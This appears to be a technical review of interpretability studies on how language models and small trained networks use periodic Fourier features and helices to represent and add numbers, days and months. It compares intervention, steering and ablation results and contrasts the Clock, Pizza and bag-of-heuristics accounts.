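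For the intervention, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations on the day's token to their five leading principal components and fitted a probe from those to a circle of period 7, or 12 for months. If W holds the five components and P is the probe, the edit amounts to

h′ = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(c′ − PWh̄)

where h̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, c′ is the point on the circle for the new day, and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which turns a change on the circle back into a change in the five components. Everything outside the circle is set by h̄, so it no longer indicates which day the prompt named. This prevents the rest of the original activation from competing with the edit.

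The researchers measured how far the edit shifted the model's preference from the original answer to the new one, and compared this with the shift from replacing the day's whole activation. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. Changing the circle usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest of the activation alone. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

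In another test on Mistral, the researchers moved the point to many positions inside and outside the normal circle. The answer depended mainly on the angle, which suggests that later layers use the point's direction, rather than its exact position, to determine the day. The plane from the sparse autoencoder also worked, shifting the preference by an average of 2.01 at layer 8, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. It was also more robust when the researchers applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, where it still shifted the preference by 2.32 while the fitted plane had essentially no effect.

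The edits by Engels and colleagues support the claim that later layers use the circle to identify the day or month named in the prompt. They don't establish the researchers' broader view that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks, because any code that identified the day or month would pass the same test, whatever the model did with it next. Feucht and colleagues studied the later step on the last token, where the model combines the month with the offset. The two results can both be correct if the model reads August from a circle of months, converts it to 8, and adds 6 in base ten. The studies used different versions of Llama and different wordings, but both found the circle on the token that names the day or month.

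### The same test on Llama and Gemma

Juan and colleagues (October 2026) provide the most direct comparison between models. They took the subspace that DAS found in each model, ordered its directions by how closely they aligned with the Fourier planes, and swapped only some of them between prompts.

In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the 11 most aligned of 16 directions recovered about 84 percent of the full effect, and swapping the other five alone had little effect. In Gemma 4 12B, swapping the 11 most aligned of 22 directions recovered about 23 percent, and swapping the other 11 recovered about 7 percent. The full effect in Gemma appeared only when the researchers swapped both groups together.

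The 11 directions behind the 84 percent figure come from the subspace that DAS learned and lie mostly outside the Fourier planes, so the figure doesn't mean that the planes themselves carry 84 percent of the effect. The average squared cosine between these directions and the Fourier directions was 13.1 percent in Llama (a typical angle of about 69 degrees) and 2.6 percent in Gemma (81 degrees). Both overlaps are above chance, since random subspaces of the same sizes would give about 0.4 and 0.6 percent. The comparison also keeps 69 percent of the causal directions in Llama but only half of them in Gemma. Repeating the swap with 11 random directions from each subspace would show how much of the difference between the models comes from these proportions.

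Juan and colleagues also steered the Fourier features directly, which avoids this problem. The intended number became the top prediction in 52 percent of interventions in Llama. In Gemma the rate was about 5 percent, near chance, at every layer and prompt position they tried, so one badly chosen site can't easily explain the failure.

Gemma does have periodic structure to steer. The circle for period 10 begins to appear around layer 35 of 48 and is clear by layer 38. One possible reason for the difference is that Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, while Llama writes any number below 1,000 as a single token. Llama therefore has to compute the whole answer before writing its next token, whereas Gemma can write the first digit before computing the last.

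Another experiment in the same study shows that the model can keep that information until it writes a later digit. Juan and colleagues split Gemma's 22 causal directions into 9 that affect the digit about to be written and 13 that the output layer can't read. Swapping only the 13 produced the complete new answer in 3 to 6 percent of cases. But when the old and new numbers shared their first digit, as 52 and 57 do, and the model had already written that digit, the swap changed the next digit to the new one 77.6 percent of the time.

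An edit can therefore seem to have no effect on the next token and still control the one after it. This helps explain why neither half of the causal subspace was enough alone, since a complete two-digit answer needs both digits. It doesn't explain why swapping the Fourier features in Gemma recovered only 23 percent, because those swaps were scored on the complete answer.

### Rotating the last digit of a count

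*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports the clearest null result. A probe could decode a period-10 sine and cosine from the last layer of all six counting models. Dai and Fan rotated this pair by the angle that corresponds to adding between 1 and 9 items. If a model used the pair to produce its last digit, a rotation for three extra items should turn 42 into 45.

Rotating the decoded periodic features changed the answer in 0 to 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the intended number. Rotating a random plane changed the answer as often. Transplanting the periodic directions from a run with a different count did not produce that count's answer either, and removing those directions did not change any of the 20 answers tested.

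Editing the decoded circle did not affect the answer, but other edits at the same site did. Replacing the whole activation with one from another prompt transferred that prompt's answer in 20 of 20 trials per model. In five of the six models, replacing only the part along the answer tokens' output vectors was enough. Replacing the rest did not transfer the answer, even though it made up 74 to 99 percent of the squared length of the difference between the two activations.

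For some of the models, though, the rotation could not have worked on multi-digit counts. An edit to the last layer can affect only the next token, because the model doesn't use that layer's output to compute later tokens. Models such as Gemma write each digit as a separate token, so the edit could affect only the first digit of a two-digit count, but a period-10 circle encodes the last digit. The null result is more informative for a model such as Llama 3.3 70B, which writes the whole count as one token.

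The test also came late in the computation. When Dai and Fan used a broader subspace to shift the count on all the item tokens at middle layers, the answers of three models moved by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing the activations of the last eight items set the exact starting count for a continuation in 10 of 13 cases. These edits show where the models store a count that they later use. They weren't restricted to periodic features, so they don't show whether a period-10 circle matters at those earlier sites.

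Gemma 4 26B was a partial exception to the null result. A subspace fitted without assuming a circular structure to the digits of the count transferred the answer in 88 percent of the informative trials at the last layer. A model can therefore have a digit code that affects its answers even when rotating the sine and cosine has no effect.

### Edits outside the normal range

The factor of 10 in Llama is a reason for caution. In a Fourier plane where sums lie on a circle of radius r, two sums can differ by at most 2r. An edit that moves a point from radius r to radius 10r shifts it by between 9r and 11r, at least 4.5 times that maximum. Later layers never received such activations in training, and their response may be unrelated to how they normally add.

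The exact size of the edit is also uncertain, because the pseudocode of Feucht and colleagues divides each change by the length of the probe's weight vector and the formula in their main text does not. Only the pseudocode version moves the probe's prediction exactly to the target. If the weight vectors have length less than one, the main-text version makes too small a change to reach the target, and part of the factor of 10 would compensate for that.

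Feucht and colleagues suggest a different reason for the large factor, which is that the features at layer 18 don't fully override what happens later. The unedited part of the activation still supports the original sum, and later layers can read the original numbers again from earlier tokens. Levy and Geva's edit to single digits kept the circle at its normal size and usually missed the intended number. A successful large edit is therefore good evidence that the direction can influence the answer, but weak evidence about how much it normally does. Plotting the success rate against α, with random planes edited by the same amount, would help distinguish the direction's normal influence from the effect of a large edit.

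Ablation can also take activations outside their normal range. Setting the 28 neurons to zero is a mild example, because their activations vary between positive and negative values and often come close to zero. Reversing their signs did more damage, leaving addition accuracy at 3 percent. Even an interchange intervention can combine values from two real prompts in a way that never occurs in normal use.

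### Can a learned subspace create its own effect?

DAS searches for directions that change the output, so it may find some that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) made this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For example, suppose one coordinate of the activation equals a feature z, but no later layer uses it. A second coordinate is always zero on these prompts, although later layers would respond if it changed. The network actually computes the answer elsewhere.

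Now swap the activations along the diagonal between the two coordinates. If the feature is z_o in the original prompt and z_c in the counterfactual one, the activation (z_o, 0) becomes

(z_o + ½(z_c − z_o), ½(z_c − z_o))

The intervention changes the second coordinate from zero to half the difference between the two values. Later layers respond to that coordinate, so the answer moves in the predicted direction. Swapping either coordinate alone leaves the answer unchanged, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is zero in both prompts. The diagonal carries the feature only because the intervention has connected the two coordinates.

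Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also exclude explanations that most people would accept as correct. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their subspaces. Geiger developed DAS and is a senior author of the Llama study by Feucht and colleagues. They are right that a distributed code may work only as a whole, so the failure of its separate parts doesn't prove an illusion. But a successful swap doesn't rule one out either, so further evidence is needed to tell.

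In Llama, that evidence is fairly good. Feucht and colleagues trained their subspaces separately on each task, yet swaps between tasks had predictable results that the training had never rewarded. The 28 neurons are parts of the network itself, and they are active on ordinary prompts, unlike the silent coordinate in the example. This objection applies less to the Fourier probes because nobody trained them to change the output. However, an edit at ten times the normal radius could still disturb a direction that is usually silent.

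In Gemma, the two halves of the causal subspace recovered 23 and 7 percent separately and everything when combined. This looks more like the example, but the split between current and later digits is a simpler explanation for at least some of it. Juan and colleagues could check this further by measuring how much each direction varies across unedited prompts and whether later layers respond to that variation.

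### Where the edits worked

The experiments with large effects either removed the competing copies of the original value or overpowered them.

| Experiment | Site of the edit | What still supports the original answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, five waves removed | The only MLP, just before the output | Almost nothing | Accuracy falls to about chance |
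| Engels and colleagues, new point on the circle | The day's token, early layers | Little, because the rest is averaged | Close to replacing the whole activation |
| Feucht and colleagues, steering at α = 10 | Last token, layer 18 | Other directions, earlier tokens | Intended answer on average, with failures on some prompts |
| Juan and colleagues, steering in Gemma | Several layers and positions | Other causal directions | About 5 percent, near chance |
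| *A minimal probe of task modeling*, rotation | Last token, last layer | Everything outside one plane | 0 to 6 of 180 answers change |

Timing probably also matters. Llama's sum first becomes controllable on the last token at layer 18, so an edit there comes just as later layers begin to use it. The rotation in the counting models came after the answer had formed, and the deletion in the date-duration study with Gemma 2 2B came at layer 1, long before the model had collected the dates. Neither null result shows that the feature is unused at every layer.

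Timing doesn't explain the failure in Gemma 4 12B as easily, because Juan and colleagues tried several layers there. A real difference remains between that model and Llama, but the two also differ in size, training and tokeniser. To test the tokeniser's role, researchers could train two otherwise identical models on the same text, one with a token for each digit and one with a token for each number up to 999, and steer both at the layer where the sum appears. They should score each digit separately, so that an edit that changes only the second digit still counts as an effect.

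## If the periodic features are used, do they identify the algorithm?

Editing the periodic features in Llama-3.1-8B can change its sums, but this doesn't show how the model adds, because several procedures use the same sines and cosines. Researchers know most about small networks trained only on modular addition, and even there they disagree about whether the networks share one algorithm.

### Addition modulo 113

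Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It first memorised the training pairs, and became nearly perfect on the others only after about 10,000 passes over the data. They found that the trained network adds in three steps, using a handful of frequencies w = 2πk/113:

1. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
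2. Attention and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights give every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

and add up the scores from all the frequencies.

The correct answer scores 1 at each frequency. With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer totals 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6, because the waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

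The evidence from the weights concerns the last two steps. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the network's final matrix gives a single map from the 512 neurons to the 113 answers. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this map almost exactly. The researchers then measured what the neurons send along each direction. For the cosine at k = 14, the two largest terms were

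44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity in step 2 requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the observed coefficients are close to this. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance.

In ablations, removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70 percent. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. A probe on the embeddings would also find a sixth strong frequency, which the later parts of the network don't seem to use.

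The network relied on these frequencies before it could generalise. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its loss on the test pairs stayed high, but removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt its performance on the training pairs.

Few claims about a network's algorithm have this much support, but the evidence is weakest for step 2, where the network has to multiply a wave in *a* by a wave in *b*.

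### Multiplying or averaging

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a network can solve the task without that multiplication. They call the procedure above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle.

Take 8 + 6 modulo 12, where the answer is 2. Each step on the circle is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, with coordinates (−1, 0). The Clock multiplies the coordinates:

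cosine = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

sine = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

This point is at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and gets (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle at 210 degrees. That angle is half of 240 + 180, so doubling it gives 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees after subtracting a full turn. Doubling also works for other pairs with the same answer. The average for 1 + 1 is at 30 degrees, directly opposite 210, and twice 30 is also 60.

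Absolute values are enough to double the angle approximately. Networks of this kind compute them easily from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For an average (x, y), one version is

cosine ≈ |x| − |y| = 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32

sine ≈ (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = (1.18 − 0.32)/1.41 = 0.61

The result points to about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is 2.

The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Modulo 12, the pairs 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 both average to the centre, although their answers are 10 and 0. In general, the Pizza's score for a candidate c is

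|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero for opposite numbers. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. In a Pizza network trained on addition modulo 59, accuracy was 32.8 percent when the researchers kept one circle in the embeddings and 91.4 percent when they kept three.

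The extra factor allows tests for the Pizza. One test divides the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b by its spread over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 in the Pizza network, where the difference largely determined the score, and 0.85 in a Clock network. Another test compares how the output responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza averages the embeddings, so the two responses should be the same. Their cosine similarity was 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock network. Finally, with one circle isolated at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 75 percent of it.

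A Fourier probe could distinguish the Clock from the Pizza between the embeddings and the MLP, but not at the embeddings or after the MLP. The Pizza's average is a function of a plus a function of b, so over complete cycles it predicts the cosine of the sum with an R² of zero. With the Clock, the R² would already be 1 at that point if attention did the multiplying.

The frequency ablation of Nanda and colleagues doesn't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza well either. The Pizza's extra factor averages 0.64, so keeping only the waves in a + b would leave a weaker copy of the correct wave, and the network would still answer correctly. Their variance figures are more informative, because a wave in a + b explains only 81 percent of the variance of an ideal Pizza output, well below the 93 to 98 percent they measured.

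Zhong and colleagues found that the architecture influences which procedure a network learns. Standard attention favoured the Clock, because it can do the multiplication the Clock needs. Constant attention favoured the Pizza, and intermediate settings seemed to produce mixtures. Only about a third of their one-layer networks had embeddings whose leading components were nearly pure waves. Some of the others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

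### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They found that nearly all first-layer neurons, in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention, receive an input close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

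where φ and φ′ are fixed offsets. A ReLU neuron is active only when this input is positive.

Such a neuron roughly detects remainders. In addition modulo 66, a wave with k = 11 repeats every 6 numbers. With no offset, it is positive only for numbers that leave a remainder of 5, 0 or 1 when divided by 6. Modulo 67, the same k gives a wave that repeats every 6.09 numbers, so it is positive near multiples of 6.09. A set of numbers that share a remainder is a coset, and McCracken and colleagues call the set of numbers near multiples of 6.09 an approximate coset.

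The network then combines detectors at several frequencies, much as the Chinese remainder theorem combines remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 is 10. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score clearly above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for the correct answer to lead by 10 percent of its own score at least half the time.

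In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later challenged the evidence for the Clock. In one of the Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, they found that the inputs to neurons with the same frequency lay on the same disc as the Pizza's averages. Two principal components explained more than 99 percent of the inputs' variance. After training hundreds of networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. They also found that neither the spread test nor the gradient test always separates the two architectures. They think both tests mainly detect whether neurons have different offsets for a and b.

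This is good evidence against a pure Clock. Whether all these networks run the same algorithm depends on how coarsely one describes it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that the two architectures differ strongly in gradient symmetry on average, and that a few neurons in the networks with standard attention respond to a wave in the sum itself. The template of McCracken and colleagues requires only several frequencies, with neurons at each one that pick out different approximate cosets. If researchers know that a network uses periodic features, they have most of what they need to show that it fits this template, but they still don't know whether it multiplies or averages. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks differently, as majority voting among Fourier components.

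### The helix in GPT-J

Pretrained models are much harder to analyze. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, uses their helix, which combines a line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In one test, inserting the helix raised the score for the correct sum by 7.21, while inserting the number's real activation raised it by 8.34. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83. The first nine principal components, the nine directions that capture the most variance, raised it by only 6.13.

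The helix also outperformed the principal components when the researchers fitted it on 80 percent of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had little effect. Deleting the helix's directions did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation. GPT-J therefore appears to add with information that the helix contains. For some other tasks, the helix leaves out some information. When the model multiplied by 1.5, for example, the helix scored 5.16 and the principal components scored 6.65.

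Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The model can answer 80 percent of the prompts with only about 1 percent of the neurons active and the others held at their average. The researchers fitted the inputs of these neurons with a line and waves in a, b and a + b. With the fitted values, the model kept roughly three quarters of the performance it had with the actual values.

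"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that models add a and b by combining their helices into a helix for a + b, a procedure it calls the Clock. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the trigonometric step that combines the helices. They show waves in a and b going in and waves in a + b coming out, but the Pizza algorithm or a lookup table would produce the same pattern, so this evidence doesn't establish that the models use the Clock. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had less effect on the answer, and the researchers suspect that this model uses a modified algorithm.

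They also suggest that a model would use circles because a straight line is too imprecise for addition. A line fitted to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 has an R² of 0.997 but leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number. Adding positions on that line gives the right answer for fewer than 20 percent of sums up to 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80 percent right.

### Neurons that detect simple patterns

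In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue instead that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models use a "bag of heuristics". This is a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it.

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic. Some of these neurons are active when the result lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180. Others respond to a remainder, to a digit pattern such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or to two equal operands. A neuron in the first MLP is active for numbers that end in 8. Many neurons support the correct answer at once, and no single neuron determines it.

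To classify a neuron, the researchers count the prompts that fit a candidate pattern, take the same number of prompts that activate the neuron most, and accept the match if the two sets overlap by at least 60 percent. For neurons that write directly to the answer, they first multiply the activation by the neuron's effect on the correct answer. They classified 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way. This figure would mean more with a baseline for unimportant neurons, because a neuron has to fit only one of many candidate patterns.

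### Why a bank of detectors passes a Fourier probe

Ten neurons that each detect a different last digit of the sum form a one-hot code, which is enough for a Fourier probe to reach a perfect R-squared at periods 2, 5 and 10.

Range detectors supply the long periods. If each neuron covers a block of L consecutive numbers, the probe can build a staircase that follows a slow wave. Over complete cycles, its R² at period T is about

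[sin(πL/T) / (πL/T)]²

Blocks of ten give an R-squared of 0.97 at period 100, the same as a tens digit, and blocks of thirty still give 0.74. A model with ten last-digit neurons and a set of blocks of ten would therefore score at least 0.97 at every period in the helix, even though each neuron follows a simple on-off rule.

A network whose neurons follow pure waves could also look like a bag of heuristics. If a neuron's activation follows a cosine of period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 3, the top tenth of its activations are exactly the sums that end in 3, so the classification procedure would match it perfectly to a last-digit pattern. If the neuron's effect on the answers follows the same cosine, the product of activation and effect is equally high for sums that end in 3 and in 8, and the neuron would match the pattern "remainder 3 on division by 5".

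### How far the two accounts agree

Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe the vectors that pass between layers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that read and write them. Both descriptions can be true of the same model. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features and regard them as part of a more complex mechanism. The two ideas are also closely related in the small networks, where a wave that passes through a ReLU neuron becomes a detector for a group of remainders. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B fit either description.

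How the neurons work together is still disputed. If a model adds angles, its neurons' offsets and output weights have to be coordinated so that one rule covers every pair of numbers. A bag of heuristics doesn't need this coordination, and some of its rules can be missing or unreliable.

GPT-J's errors do little to identify its algorithm. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were 10 too low and 27.9 percent were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry. They attribute the errors to the way the model reads the answer from the helix, since a strong period-10 wave favours every number with the correct last digit. But reliable last-digit detectors combined with weak range detectors would produce the same errors.

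Comparing errors among pairs with the same sum would be more informative. A Pizza at period 10 should be least reliable when the last digits of a and b differ by 5, and a Clock should have no such weakness. In a bag of heuristics, errors should cluster where particular rules are missing or weak. Nikankin and colleagues looked for missing rules in 50 correct and 50 incorrect prompts and found that the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average. On the incorrect prompts, those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, which could happen under either account.

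Ablating neurons can distinguish the accounts if the researcher chooses the prompts well. Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other prompts. The neurons therefore have selective effects, but neurons that follow waves would too. Removing a detector for sums that end in 3 should harm only those sums, whereas removing a neuron that follows a full cosine peaking at 3 should also harm sums that end in 8, at the bottom of the wave. There, a negative activation multiplied by a negative output weight also supports the correct answer. Llama suits this test because its neurons can have negative activations.

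| Test | If the model adds angles | If it uses independent detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among pairs with the same sum | No dependence on a − b for a Clock, a weak spot at opposite numbers for a Pizza | Clusters where particular rules are weak |
| Removing a neuron that peaks at sums ending in 3 | Harm at 3 and at 8 | Harm at 3 only |
| Withholding some combinations of digits in training | Correct last digits on the withheld pairs | Failures if the rules depend on particular pairs |

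The last test in the table concerns unseen operands. Nanda and colleagues' network was nearly perfect on pairs left out of its training, so it can't have stored a separate answer for each pair. Pretrained models have probably seen most sums of two-digit numbers, so their correct answers on such sums are weaker evidence against memorization. Kantamneni and Tegmark held some numbers out of the helix fit, but that doesn't solve this problem, because GPT-J had already seen those numbers in training.

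A researcher could instead teach a pretrained model a new set of number symbols and withhold every sum in which one number ends in 7 and the other in 8. A model that adds angles could learn the positions of 7 and 8 from other sums and should give the withheld sums a last digit of 5. Rules memorised for particular pairs of digits would fail. Remainder detectors like those of McCracken and colleagues should also succeed, since they respond to a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second. Success would be evidence against memorised rules, but the researcher would still need the comparison of pairs with the same sum to distinguish a Clock from a Pizza.
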